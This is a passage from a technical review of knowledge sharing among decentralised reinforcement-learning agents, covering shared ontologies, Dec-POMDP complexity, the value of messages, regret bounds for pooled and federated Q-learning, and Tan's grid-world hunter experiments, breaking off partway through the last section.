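# Communication and knowledge transfer among decentralised reinforcement-learning agents with a shared ontology and a bounded environment

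## Agents that learn separately and describe the world in the same terms

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error at the same time. In the decentralised form, each agent learns from its own experience, and no central computer collects everyone's data. Agents may therefore waste effort by repeating one another's mistakes. If they describe the world in the same terms, and that world is finite and common to all of them, one agent can in principle use another's discoveries directly. Whether sharing speeds up or harms the group's learning depends on what the agents send, to whom and when.

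### Learning by trial and error on a grid

An agent moves on a grid of 10 by 10 cells, where (4,2) is the cell in the fourth column from the left and the second row from the bottom. The agent's *state* is the cell it stands on, and its *actions* are up, down, left and right. Every move earns a *reward* of −1 until the agent reaches its goal cell, including a move into an obstacle or off the edge, which leaves the agent where it was. The total reward therefore measures the length of the path, as it does in the grid world of *Causal Knowledge Transfer for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2025). A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest total reward.

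The *Q-value* of an action is the total reward the agent receives if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Suppose the agent stands at (4,1), its goal is (4,6), and the only obstacle is at (4,2), which lengthens the trip from five moves to seven. The Q-value of "left" at (4,1) is then −7, and the Q-value of "up" is −8 because the agent wastes a move on the obstacle and still has seven to make.

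The agent starts without these numbers. Q-learning, the best-known way to estimate them, keeps a table with one entry for each state and action (400 here) and corrects one entry after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the new state and α the learning rate. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ, which the example sets to 1, discounts later rewards. With a table of zeros and α = 0.5, the agent's first attempt to go up from (4,1) changes that entry to 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5. "Up" now ranks below the three untried actions. The agent needs many more visits before the entries approach −7 and −8, and it must sometimes act at random, or it will keep to the first tolerable route it finds.

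Actor-critic methods train an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward to expect from each state. If the critic's estimate for (4,1) is −7 and the agent bumps into the obstacle, the outcome is one point worse than the estimate, and the actor lowers the probability of "up". Amato (2024) describes both families of method in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In larger problems a neural network replaces the table, and its *weights* hold what the agent has learned. Many such systems also store past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) and train on them repeatedly.

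### Partial views, and who does the training

Most agents see only part of their world. An agent that senses just the neighbouring cells may find two places indistinguishable, so its policy has to depend on its *history*, the sequence of its past actions and observations. The standard model for a team of such agents is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It specifies the agents, the states, each agent's actions and possible observations, the probabilities of the next state and of the observations given what everyone did, and a single reward for the whole team. Partial views make the search for good policies very large. By Amato's formula, an agent with four actions, two possible observations and three steps to take has 16,384 deterministic policies, and a pair of such agents has about 268 million combinations. If each agent has its own reward, the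 model becomes a partially observable stochastic game, of which the Dec-POMDP is a special case.

Researchers train such teams in two main ways. The most common is centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), in which the agents act alone but a central component has access to all their data during training. This component may be a critic that evaluates each actor using what all the agents observed and did. Decentralised training and execution (DTDE), which Amato abbreviates to DTE, has no central component. In its simplest version, each agent runs an ordinary single-agent method and treats the others as part of the environment. Agents that must learn while deployed, with no central simulator to train in, have to use DTDE.

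Agents can still exchange messages under DTDE. Ding and Pournaras (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures*, describe a repeating cycle using the example of traffic signals. Each junction learns from its own queues and waiting times, shares some of what it has learned with neighbouring junctions, and merges what it receives into its own policy, for instance by taking a weighted average of network weights.

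### The same terms for the same finite world

Computer scientists borrowed the word "ontology" from philosophy, where it means an account of what exists, and gave it a narrower meaning. *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing* (Gruber, 1993) defines an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization", which in practice means a statement of the objects and relations that a program can represent, with definitions that fix how to use the terms. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body for agent software, built its model of communication on the assumption that two agents in conversation share an ontology of their subject and so attach the same meaning to the same symbols. Without a shared ontology, the same information can appear under different terms, as in the FIPA (2000) example of two databases of aircraft parts,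 one of which files it under "name" and the other under "nomenclature".

FIPA also allows ontologies that exist only implicitly, in the agents' code, and this is the usual case for learning agents. The programmer numbers the cells, lists the actions, chooses the labels and gives every agent the same scheme. For learners, then, a *shared ontology* means that all agents use the same states, actions and labels with the same meanings. The agents can still have different information. As Gruber puts it, "each knows things the other does not", and agents with identical information would have nothing to send each other.

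A *bounded environment* is a finite world whose set of possible states is fixed and the same for all agents. Korte and colleagues call such a world a "discrete-tabular environment", in which one can list every state, action and transition. *Contextual Knowledge Sharing in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Decentralized Communication and Coordination* (Du, Thudumu and colleagues, 2025) is unusual in explicitly assuming both a shared ontology and a bounded environment.

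Two agents, A and B, are on the 10 by 10 grid. A runs into something at (4,2), records "cell (4,2): obstacle" and sends the record to B, which has never been near that cell. B's map already has an entry for (4,2) that refers to the same cell, and both agents use "obstacle" to mean that no move into a cell succeeds. B can therefore copy the label into its map without translation or further trials, and every route it plans from then on will avoid the cell.

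Suppose instead that A counts rows from the bottom and B from the top. A's (4,2) is then B's (4,9). B would avoid a free cell and still walk into the obstacle, so A's report, though true, would leave B worse off than no report. Agents whose terms differ must first work out what each other's terms refer to. *Learning to Share Meaning in a Multi-Agent System* (Williams, 2004) addresses this problem.

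Because the environment is bounded, the agents can have a complete list of its cells. B can then tell which cells neither agent has seen, and merging two maps only requires going down the list and filling each gap from the other's copy. With three labels (free, obstacle, unknown), each cell needs two bits, and the whole map fits into 25 bytes. A bounded environment can still have many states. If a state must also include the positions of both agents and whether each of ten doors is open, the same grid has about ten million states, and a table covering all of them is much less practical than a complete map.

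### What the two assumptions leave open

Agents that agree perfectly on terms can still send each other useless messages, for example when their goals differ. Suppose B is at (4,1) and its goal is at (10,1), six cells to the right. A's record of the obstacle is still true, since facts about the world don't depend on an agent's goal, but B's best route never goes near the obstacle. Q-values generally do depend on the goal, so A's would mislead B. For A, whose goal is (4,6), "left" and "right" at (4,1) are both worth −7, whereas for B "right" is worth −6 and "left" −8.

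Korte and colleagues tested an intermediate kind of knowledge. Their agents recorded the sequence of moves that got them around an obstacle after a collision, and other agents with different goals looked up these detours and used them without further learning. The borrowed detours closed about half the gap between random exploration and a fully retrained policy. This result is plausible because a detour is partly a fact about the obstacle and partly a choice that served the original agent's goal.

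Records can also become outdated. Neither assumption prevents the obstacle at (4,2) from moving, and once it moves, A's report is false no matter how well the two agents agree on what it means.

Whether sharing knowledge helps also depends on the agents' skill. An agent that has learned little can pass on its bad habits. Wu, Zeng and Mu (2025), in *Group-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, report from their own trials that giving an advanced agent the experience of less mature ones can make its learning fail. Good advice can also become a hindrance. Castagna (2025), in *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, points out that advice which helps a beginner may later override better actions the beginner has since found for itself.

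The agents may also have different sensors and bodies. A robot with a camera might label a glass wall "free" while one with a bumper labels it "obstacle", and a ramp that one robot can climb may stop a heavier one.

*Negative transfer* occurs when received knowledge makes an agent learn more slowly, or perform worse, than it would alone. Detecting it requires a control, the same agent learning without help, because comparing two ways of sharing cannot show that both are worse than none. Measuring only learning speed could mislead, since an agent that copies a mediocre teacher may settle quickly at a mediocre level. *ASALT* (2026), a study of transfer between tasks, therefore offers a useful example by reporting both the number of steps an agent needs to reach 80% of its final return and its final win rate.

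### One world, or separate copies of it

The phrase "agents sharing knowledge" describes two different set-ups. In one, the agents act in the same world and affect each other. In the other, each agent acts in its own world, usually identical to the others, and the agents only exchange data.

The separate-copies arrangement has several names, including *concurrent* and *group-agent* reinforcement learning. *Causal Coordinated Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends concurrent learning to environments that are similar but not identical. *Group-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of self-driving cars that each learn in a different neighbourhood of one city, where the streets differ but much of the driving is the same. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, three agents with different learning algorithms played the same Atari game in separate copies and exchanged network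 weights and scores. Over 43 games, 96% of the 129 agents learned faster than they did alone. This is strong evidence that pooling helps when agents cannot interfere with one another, but the experiments did not test agents that can.

Agents that act in the same world shape each other's data. Ding and Pournaras distinguish decentralised reinforcement learning from federated learning on this basis. In federated learning, participants train a common model on separate datasets, and one participant's update does not change the others' data. By contrast, a traffic signal that clears its own queue sends the cars on to the next junction, which changes the data that junction's controller learns from.

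If A and B act in a single grid and A opens a door, the door is open for B as well, but if each has its own copy of the grid, B's door is still shut. Records from separate copies are cleaner, because in a single grid A may bump into B at (4,2) and record an obstacle there, although B moves away a moment later. Two agents in a single grid with the same excellent map and the same goal may also choose the same corridor and block it. Results from a single grid therefore mix the benefit of better information with the effects of crowding and coordination. Much of the evidence on sharing knowledge comes from only one of the two set-ups.

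### What agents can send, and what it is for

Sharing is meant to solve two problems. The more obvious one is repeated exploration. An agent that sees only the cell it stands on needs at least 99 moves to inspect an empty 10 by 10 grid, so ten agents working alone would make at least 990 moves to produce ten copies of the same map. If two agents each inspect half the grid, they need 49 moves apiece and one exchange to combine their maps.

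The other problem, which remains after training ends, is that each agent sees only part of the environment. Only an agent near a corridor can observe whether it is clear at that moment. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a review of 29 publications, describes communication as the way to combine such individual observations into a fuller picture of the state. An agent can still learn from an old record, but it needs a current one to choose its next move around a changing obstacle.

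Agents can send five kinds of thing:

- Observations: the sender passes on what it sees or has mapped, such as "cell (4,2): obstacle", and the receiver adds this to its own picture.
- Experience: the sender passes on recorded transitions, such as "at (4,1), moved up, reward −1, still at (4,1)", and the receiver learns from them as if it had made the moves itself.
- Advice: the sender names the action it would take in the receiver's situation, or, in variants that Castagna lists, sends Q-values or rates the receiver's own choice.
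- Weights: the sender passes on the parameters of its neural network, which the receiver averages with its own or adopts outright if the sender is doing better.
- Learned messages: the sender emits signals whose meaning nobody fixed beforehand, and training shapes both the signals and the receiver's response to them.

These kinds of exchange place different requirements on the shared ontology. Sharing observations requires common labels, and sharing experience requires common states and actions. Averaging weights also requires networks of the same design. Wu and colleagues' agents consult each other's policies and may adopt a better one instead of averaging weights, but this method also assumes that all the policy networks have the same architecture. Learned messages can work without agreed labels, but learning them is often not fully decentralised. Wittner describes methods that train the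 message channel centrally and let the agents operate independently only when they act. Results from these methods are evidence about centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), and may not hold for decentralised training and execution (DTDE).

The map takes only 25 bytes to send, while a modest network of 100,000 weights takes about 400 kilobytes at the usual precision each time it is shared. Agents that fully average their weights after every update also end up with the same policy, so the group may explore less widely than it would if their policies differed slightly.

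## Theory: what a message is worth and how much pooled experience speeds learning

Messages can help agents choose a better next move or learn from fewer trials, and theorists treat these uses as separate problems. They weigh a message's benefit against the resources needed to send it when the agents already know how their world works. For agents that are still learning, theorists calculate how much faster a group learns when its members pool what they find.

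### Planning for a team with partial views

*Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives the usual formal definition of the Dec-POMDP, the model of a team whose members each see part of the world. With a time limit added, the model has eight parts:

- I, a finite set of agents;
- S, a finite set of states, one of which is the start;
- Aᵢ, the actions open to agent i (a joint action **a** contains one action for each agent);
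- P(s′ | s, **a**), the probability that joint action **a** in state s leads to state s′;
- R(s, **a**), a single reward for the whole team;
- Ωᵢ, the observations that agent i can receive;
- O(**o** | **a**, s′), the probability that the agents receive the joint observation **o** after **a** has led to s′;
- H, the number of steps.

Each agent i follows a local policy πᵢ, which maps its sequence of observations so far to its next action. Together, the local policies form a joint policy π, whose value is the expected sum of the rewards R(s, **a**) over the H steps. Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding the joint policy with the highest value. A planner that knows all eight parts can do this before the agents start to act, so the problem involves no learning.

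The problem is still very hard. The three-step agent described earlier has 16,384 possible policies. By Amato's formula, a fourth step would raise that to 4¹⁵, about a billion, and two such agents would have about 10¹⁸ combinations of policies.

In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (online copy 2013, journal version 2002), Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman determined how hard it is to decide whether any policy reaches a given total reward within H steps, where H is smaller than the number of states. For one agent that sees the full state, the problem is P-complete, so a computer can solve it in time polynomial in the size of the model. For one agent with a partial view, it is PSPACE-complete, and exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. For two or more agents with partial views, it is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains the problems for which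 a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. No polynomial-time method can solve a NEXP-complete problem, and exact methods most likely need doubly exponential time, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether given types of tile can cover an n by n floor when only certain types may lie next to each other. In the game, each agent sees a randomly chosen position on the floor and names a tile for it. The team loses a point if the two tiles break a rule, for instance if they do not match at neighbouring positions or differ at the same position. Neither agent knows the other's position, so the pair can be certain of never losing a point only if both follow the same complete and correct tiling. Finding a perfect joint policy is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle. If the agents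 could tell each other their positions, they would only have to find two tiles that satisfy the rules for that pair of positions, which is easy.

Bernstein and colleagues also added a third agent that sees the entire state but has only one action and cannot send messages. The team's combined observations then determine the state, but the problem is as hard as before.

### Free messages and costly ones

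Suppose each agent can broadcast its latest observation after every step, instantly, without error and without penalty. All the agents then hold the same record of all observations. If they apply the same rule to this record, each obtains the same joint action and carries out its own part. The team therefore behaves like a single agent that receives all the observations and controls all the bodies. If the pooled observations reveal the state, the problem becomes P-complete (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011, *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*). Otherwise, the team faces the single-agent problem with a partial view. In both cases the number of joint actions can still be large, since five agents with four actions each have 1,024 of them.

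Goldman and Zilberstein add to the Dec-POMDP an alphabet of messages that all the agents understand, which amounts to assuming a shared ontology, and a penalty for every message except silence. Because of the penalty, the agents must plan when to communicate as well as how to act. Pynadath and Tambe had studied a similar model in 2002. Allowing such messages did not change the worst-case complexity of any class of problem that Goldman and Zilberstein considered. They also found that if an exchange reveals the full state to every agent, as they assume, then exchanging observations is enough for optimal control and agents gain nothing from a richer set of messages.

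Some teams don't need messages. If two robots must meet at a fixed site and each knows its own position, each should take its quickest route. Robots that can both see the weather can agree beforehand to meet at one site in sunshine and another in rain.

Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, computed how much communication adds in several standard test problems. The table gives the value of the best joint policy when agents share nothing and when they share everything with no penalty for communicating.

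| Problem | Steps | No sharing | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 10 | 15.18 | 60.51 |
| Medical evacuation by air and sea | 7 | 3.27 | 6.62 |
| Box pushing | 5 | 107.73 | 109.09 |
| Firefighting | 5 | −7.07 | −6.98 |

In Dec-Tiger, two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors. Each hears an unreliable clue, and they do best if they open the safe door together. Pooling the clues makes them surer of where the tiger is and also settles when both should act. In firefighting, a plan fixed in advance does almost as well as constant contact. The value of sharing can also change abruptly with the number of steps. In the evacuation scenario, sharing raised the value only from 3.18 to 3.20 with six steps but doubled it with seven. When the aircraft and boats could communicate only under certain conditions, they still reached 6.36 with seven steps, 96% of the value of full sharing.

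### The price of one message

Agents A and B can meet at either of two cells, X and Y. An obstacle occupies one of them, with equal probability for each. A can see which one, but B cannot. There is time for only one trip, and the team earns 10 points if both agents reach the free cell and nothing otherwise.

Without a message, B doesn't know what A sees and can do no better than always choose X. The team then earns 10 points half the time, an average of 5, whatever A does. If A reports what it sees, the team always earns 10. The report is therefore worth 5 points, and if A reports every time, the team gains only when the penalty for sending a report is less than 5 points.

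The agents can do better by agreeing beforehand that silence means "go to X". A then sends a message only when the obstacle is at X, which happens half the time. In those cases the message raises the team's reward from 0 to 10, so it is worth sending if the penalty for sending it is below 10. The table shows the average result for a low penalty and a high one.

| Rule | Message costs 3 | Message costs 7 |
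|---|---|---|
| A never reports | 5 | 5 |
| A always reports | 7 | 3 |
| A reports only an obstacle at X | 8.5 | 6.5 |

This convention needs a reliable channel, because B would take a lost message to mean that X is free.

The gain also depends on what B already expects. If the obstacle is at X only one time in ten, B earns the team 9 points on average by always going to X, and perfect information adds 1 point. The gain also shrinks if B can correct a mistake. Suppose the team loses a point for every step until the agents meet, and X and Y are six steps apart and equally far from B. Without the report, B goes to the wrong cell half the time and then walks six more steps, so the report saves three steps on average.

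Now let r be the probability that A's report is true when the agents arrive. If both act on it, the team earns 10r on average, and the report is worth 10r − 5. It is worth 3 points at r = 0.8 and nothing at r = 0.5. Below that, trusting the report is worse than ignoring it, which is negative transfer. Because r can fall when A's sensor is poor or when the obstacle moves while the agents travel, the formula covers both the sender's competence and the freshness of its information.

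### Pooling transitions while learning

Learners must estimate the probabilities and rewards from experience. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a monograph that concentrates on finite problems, uses two measures of how well an agent learns. *Sample complexity* is the number of samples an agent needs to bring its error below a chosen level with high probability. *Regret* is the reward an optimal policy would have collected minus the reward the agent collected while learning. Group regret is the sum of all the agents' regret.

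In an early result from 1991, Steven Whitehead showed that n agents able to observe everything about one another can learn in as little as about 1/n of the time a single agent needs. Researchers now call this *linear speedup*. It is to be expected when n agents produce n transitions at every step and each agent can learn from all of them.

*Provably Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Fully Decentralized Communication* (Lidard, Madhushani and Leonard, 2021) gives a guarantee for agents that have no central server and can talk only to their neighbours in a network. Each of M agents acts in its own copy of the same finite decision process, so its actions don't affect the other agents' environments. The agents use Q-learning and start every table entry at the highest possible value, which encourages them to try new actions. After each move, an agent sends its neighbours the transition,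 labelled with the step, the episode and its own name. The neighbours pass it on until it has travelled a set number of hops. Each agent updates its table with every transition that reaches it.

The update also adds a bonus to actions that the agents have seldom tried. The bonus shrinks as the number of recorded trials grows, and is smaller for agents in larger groups of mutual contacts. In a group of 16 it is a quarter of what a lone agent would use, because the other 15 are exploring too.

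One agent learning alone has a regret of at most about √(H⁴SAT), where H is the number of steps in an episode, S and A are now the numbers of states and actions, and T is the total number of steps the agent takes. For M isolated agents, the bound on total regret is M times as large. Lidard and colleagues prove that with full communication the group's regret is at most about √(MH⁴SAT), which is √M times smaller than the bound for isolated agents. This matches the rate for a single central learner that runs all the episodes.

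If one isolated agent's regret is at most R, sixteen isolated agents lose up to 16R in total, and sixteen that pool everything lose up to 4R in total, or R/4 each. The saving is fourfold because the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so sixteen times the data cuts the error to a quarter. For the same reason, each agent needs only a sixteenth as many samples to reach a given accuracy. For M agents, Lidard and colleagues state a smaller saving in samples, a factor of √M, but dividing their regret bound by the number of episodes gives a factor of M.

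Their general bound also depends on the network. It multiplies the group's regret by √χ, where χ is the smallest number of subgroups the agents can be divided into so that all members of each subgroup are within message range of each other. For 16 agents in a line, each linked only to the agents beside it, the leading term is as follows.

| Hops a message may travel | Groups needed | Group regret | Regret per agent |
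|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16R | R |
| 1 | 8 | 11.3R | 0.71R |
| 3 | 4 | 8R | 0.5R |
| 15 | 1 | 4R | 0.25R |

Three hops are enough to halve the regret, and the remaining twelve halve it again.

The bound describes long runs, because its final formula omits a start-up term that appears in the derivation. Each agent has such a term, which is proportional to the number of state-action pairs and which pooling does not reduce. It becomes smaller than the term the formula keeps only once each agent has taken more than about M × S × A steps, which is 6,400 for 16 agents on the 10 by 10 grid. Duplicated exploration makes such a term plausible, since agents with identical tables and the same starting cell choose the same actions. If chance affects the outcomes, sixteen trials of one move give sixteen independent samples, but on a grid where moves always succeed, they give the same fact sixteen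 times. On such a grid, sharing helps with early exploration only if the agents behave differently.

Lidard and colleagues used a small simulation to test whether transitions help agents other than the one that collected them. Four agents, A to D, were linked in a line and learned to steer towards a landmark, each from its own corner. For the test, the starting corners of A and D, which had no direct link, were swapped. When messages could travel three hops, both agents did better from the corner where only the other had practised. The transitions were relevant because all four agents had nearly the same goal.

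### Deciding when to synchronise

Passing on every transition may cost too much. Dubey and Pentland (2021), in *Provably Efficient Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, let agents learn alone until one of them has gathered enough new information, and then have all of them exchange their transitions through a server. Their method describes each state and action by d numerical features. In a finite world one can use one feature for each state-action pair, and the test for "enough new information" then becomes easy to read. For each pair, and separately for each step of the episode, the agent computes

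log [ (old visits + new visits + 1) / (old visits + 1) ],

where "old" visits are those at that step that the group had pooled at the last exchange and "new" visits are the agent's own since then. It adds up the results for each step and calls for an exchange when any of these sums reaches a threshold divided by the number of episodes since the last exchange.

The first visit to a pair that nobody has tried adds log 2, about 0.69. A pair with 99 pooled visits needs 100 new ones to add as much. The test therefore measures novelty rather than the amount of data. An agent makes one visit per episode at each step. With a threshold of 10, it calls for an exchange after four episodes if its visits at some step were all to different untried pairs. If only two of those visits were to different untried pairs and the rest were to well-known ones, it calls for an exchange after about eight episodes.

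A low threshold leads to frequent exchanges and regret close to a central learner's, while a very high one leaves the agents isolated. Dubey and Pentland show that an intermediate threshold, growing in proportion to the length of the run, keeps regret at the central learner's rate and the number of episodes with an exchange below a fixed limit, however long the run. They put this limit at the order of dHM³, but substituting the threshold into their own formula for communication gives a smaller figure, 2dHM + 4H. For 16 agents on the 10 by 10 grid (d = 400) with 20-step episodes, this is about 256,000 episodes, so the limit only restricts communication in runs longer than that.

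### Averaging estimates instead of sending data

In *federated* Q-learning, agents keep their transitions and exchange their estimates. Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*, describe the procedure for M agents that each have a simulator of the same finite world:

1. All the agents start from the same Q-table.
2. Each agent draws one simulated transition for every state and action and moves each entry of its table towards the new sample. It repeats this many times without communicating.
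3. At a scheduled time, every agent sends its table to a server.
4. The server averages the tables entry by entry and returns the result, which replaces all the local tables.

If four agents estimate the value of one action as −7.2, −8.6, −8.4 and −7.8, all four continue from the average, −8.0. This average is meaningful because each entry refers to the same state and action in every table. Neural network weights have no such fixed meaning, so these proofs do not carry over directly to weight averaging. The central server only computes the average, which the agents could do themselves by broadcasting their tables to each other.

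In *The Sample-Communication Complexity Trade-off in Federated Q-learning* (2024), Salgia and Chi proved that, with intermittent communication, adding agents does not speed up learning unless the agents communicate at least about 1/(1−γ) times, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here γ is the discount factor, and 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter, for example 100 when γ = 0.99.

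The difficulty comes from the maximum in the Q-learning update. Suppose a state has two actions whose true values are both 0, and each agent independently estimates each value as +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger of an agent's two estimates is +1 three times out of four, so it averages 0.5. If a hundred agents each take the maximum and then average the results, they also get about 0.5, because averaging removes errors that differ between agents but not the upward bias they share. If they average their estimates before taking the maximum, the error falls to about 0.06.

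Agents can therefore take the maximum over the last averaged table instead of their own current one, as the agents in Jiao and colleagues' work do. A reward at the goal then reaches the values of cells one move further away with each round, so agents need about 100 rounds if the next 100 steps matter. This informal argument gives the same order as the proved bound.

Salgia and Chi also constructed an algorithm that reaches the bound and keeps the linear speedup. It works in stages. At the start of each stage, the agents jointly use a large batch of samples to estimate the effect of one update to the current table. For the rest of the stage, they estimate only the corrections to this result, which are small and so need few samples.

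Jiao and colleagues extended federated Q-learning to agents that run indefinitely and try to maximise their average reward per step. To estimate the best average reward to within ε, each agent needs about SAh³/(Mε³) samples and the group needs about h/ε rounds. The *span* h measures how much the starting state can affect total long-run reward. In one of their two schedules, each agent draws about k²/M samples of every state-action pair in round k. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a span of 1 and an error of 0.01 require 100 rounds. Over those rounds, a single agent working alone draws about 338,000 samples of each pair, while each of 16 agents draws about 21,000.

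The number of rounds does not depend on the number of agents, M, but total traffic grows with M because every agent sends a table in each round. The schedule also sets a minimum number of samples per round, so beyond a certain group size, adding agents brings no further benefit.

Linear speedup compares a group with one agent running the same algorithm, which may be slow. To find a policy within ε of the best, the federated method with M agents needs about h⁵/(Mε⁵) samples of each pair per agent. Jiao and colleagues list a more elaborate single-agent method, by Lee and colleagues, that needs about h²/ε². With h = 1 and ε = 0.1, the federated method needs 100,000/M samples and the single-agent method needs 100. Leaving out constants again, the federated method needs a thousand agents to bring each agent's sample count down to that of the single-agent method.

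### Agents whose environments differ

If the agents' worlds differ slightly, each agent's data is slightly wrong for the others. Dubey and Pentland measure the difference by ξ, the largest gap between any two agents in transition probabilities or rewards. Their regret bound then gains a factor that grows as 2ξ√(dMT), with T now counting episodes. Comparing it with the bound for isolated agents suggests that pooling helps only while ξ is below about 1/(2√(dT)). With 400 state-action pairs and 10,000 episodes, the limit is 0.00025. Such bounds are often loose, so the exact limit matters less than the fact that it shrinks as the agents gain experience. The bias in borrowed data stays the same while an agent's own errors fall, so data from a similar world can speed up learning at first and slow it later.

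Agents can correct for larger differences between their worlds if they know what causes them. Dubey and Pentland describe each agent's world to it in k numbers and let it learn how these numbers change the outcomes. Pooling then helps only if k is small compared with √M, where M is the number of agents. With a hundred agents, k must be well under ten.

In *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents*, Mangold, Berthier and Moulines (2026) analysed agents that average their estimates. SARSA resembles Q-learning, but it updates towards the value of the action the agent takes next rather than that of the best available action. Each agent makes several local updates in its own environment, then a server averages the parameters and all the agents adopt the resulting policy. The agents share states and actions, but their transition probabilities and rewards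 may differ.

Earlier analyses found an error that never disappears when the agents' environments differ. Mangold and colleagues show that this error came from measuring progress against the best solution for an imaginary average of all the environments. The parameters actually approach a different point, where the agents' expected updates cancel out, and they get arbitrarily close to it if the learning steps are small enough. Between rounds of averaging, each agent drifts towards its own solution, which causes an error that grows with the number of local updates. This error vanishes if the agents average their parameters after every update, or if only their rewards differ.

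The shared solution need not suit any one agent. Mangold and colleagues bound its distance from each agent's own optimum by a quantity that grows with the differences in the agents' transitions and rewards. Suppose an agent is in the middle of a five-cell corridor, and A's goal is at the left end and B's at the right. For A, "left" is worth −2 and "right" −4, and for B the values are reversed. The averaged table gives −3 for both actions, which is the exact average but does not tell either agent which way to move. In the theory, more frequent averaging can correct drift but not the harm caused by conflicting goals.

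Part of the linear speedup remains. The sampling noise falls in proportion to the number of agents, so the group gains most when it needs high precision and the environments differ only moderately. Other error terms do not shrink as the group grows. One of them arises because successive states of a single run resemble each other and so carry less information than independent samples.

In the experiments, half the agents learned in one random ten-state environment and half in another. Larger groups, of up to 100 agents, reached more precise solutions. Averaging every 100 updates caused little bias, but averaging every 10,000 kept the agents from reaching a satisfactory solution. On CartPole, a standard balancing task, groups of neural-network agents in identical copies of the task learned faster and more steadily than a single agent, unless they averaged too rarely. Rewards then dropped just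 after each averaging.

### What the learning proofs assume

The guarantees for learners assume finite tables or a known list of features, and most also assume identical environments. The finite world corresponds to the bounded environment, and the common labels correspond to the shared ontology. Chen and colleagues note that even in single-agent learning, sharp and complete results exist only for relatively basic settings.

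Jiao and colleagues also let every agent sample any state and action at will. This removes the need to explore, so their speedup does not show whether sharing prevents agents from searching the same places twice.

The most important restriction in these proofs is that the agents do not interact. Each acts in its own copy of the world. If two agents share a 10 by 10 grid and can block each other, the state must include both positions, so the number of state-action pairs rises from 400 (100 states and 4 actions) to 160,000 (10,000 states and 16 joint actions). In a bound like that of Lidard and colleagues, this would multiply the regret by 20, whereas pooling two agents' experience divides it by only about 1.4.

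Dubey and Pentland prove a regret bound for agents that act in the same environment and affect each other. Their agents all see the complete state and everyone's actions, so the result does not cover agents with partial views.

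## Grid-world experiments with hunters that share sensations, episodes and policies

The proofs about learners mostly concern agents in separate worlds. Ming Tan's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1993) put learners with partial views into a single world and compared groups that communicated with groups of the same size that did not. Several agents usually outperform one because there are more of them, so a fair test has to keep the group size constant. Tan also estimated how many bits each kind of exchange requires.

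### The hunting task

Hunters on a small grid learn to catch prey that move at random. At each step every hunter and prey moves one cell up, down, left or right, and several may share a cell. A hunter catches a prey by landing in its cell. It receives a reward for the capture and a penalty for every move without one.

Each hunter sees prey only within a square field of view, whose depth is the number of cells it reaches in each direction. The hunter's state is the position of the nearest prey relative to itself, or a single default state if it sees none. A hunter with a depth of 2 therefore has 26 possible states, 25 for the prey's relative position and one default. The state does not include other hunters.

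The hunters use tabular Q-learning and pick action a in state x with probability

P(a | x) = e^(Q(x, a)/T) / Σ e^(Q(x, b)/T),

where the sum runs over all actions b. A higher temperature T makes the choice more random. Tan counted the steps per capture in training, while the hunters still chose in this way, and again in a test after learning had settled, when they always took the action with the highest Q-value. Independent learners, the benchmark, caught prey much faster than hunters that moved at random.

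### Reports from a scout

The first experiment paired one hunter with a scout that wandered at random and could not catch prey. At every step, the scout sent the hunter its action and its sensation. The hunter knew where the scout had started relative to itself, so it could keep track of the scout and convert its sightings into positions relative to itself. If the scout is five cells to the hunter's right and sees a prey two cells to its own left, the prey is three cells to the hunter's right. This works only if both use the same directions and units, which is a small shared ontology. The hunter used the scout's report only when it saw no prey itself.

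The hunter caught prey sooner with a scout than without one, and the gain grew with the depth of the scout's view. For the scout with the shallowest view, the gain in training was not statistically significant.

Reports also give the hunter more states to learn, so they help only if the extra information makes up for the larger table. On a 10 by 10 grid, the prey can be up to nine cells away in either direction along each axis, so reports increase the number of states from 26 to 362 for a hunter with a visual depth of 2.

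Tan then let two hunters scout for each other while they hunted, and compared them with two independent hunters at three depths of view.

| Depth of view | Mutual scouts in training | Mutual scouts in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Shallowest | Worse | No significant difference |
| Middle | No significant difference | Better |
| Deepest | Better | Better |

The reports were true at every visual depth, and both hunters were pursuing the same prey. Tan's explanation for the bad result is that a short-sighted hunter could not stay with a prey long enough for its partner to learn to catch up. The partner sets off towards a reported prey, but the report stops a step or two later, returning the partner to the default state of seeing nothing. Q-learning then updates the move's value using the value of that default state, so the partner is slow to learn that approaching a distant prey is worthwhile.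 This is negative transfer in learning speed. It also bears on freshness, because a sighting of a moving target is useful only if further sightings follow.

### One policy, averaged policies and replayed episodes

In the second experiment the hunters shared no sensations, and either of the two could catch the single prey alone. Tan tried four arrangements:

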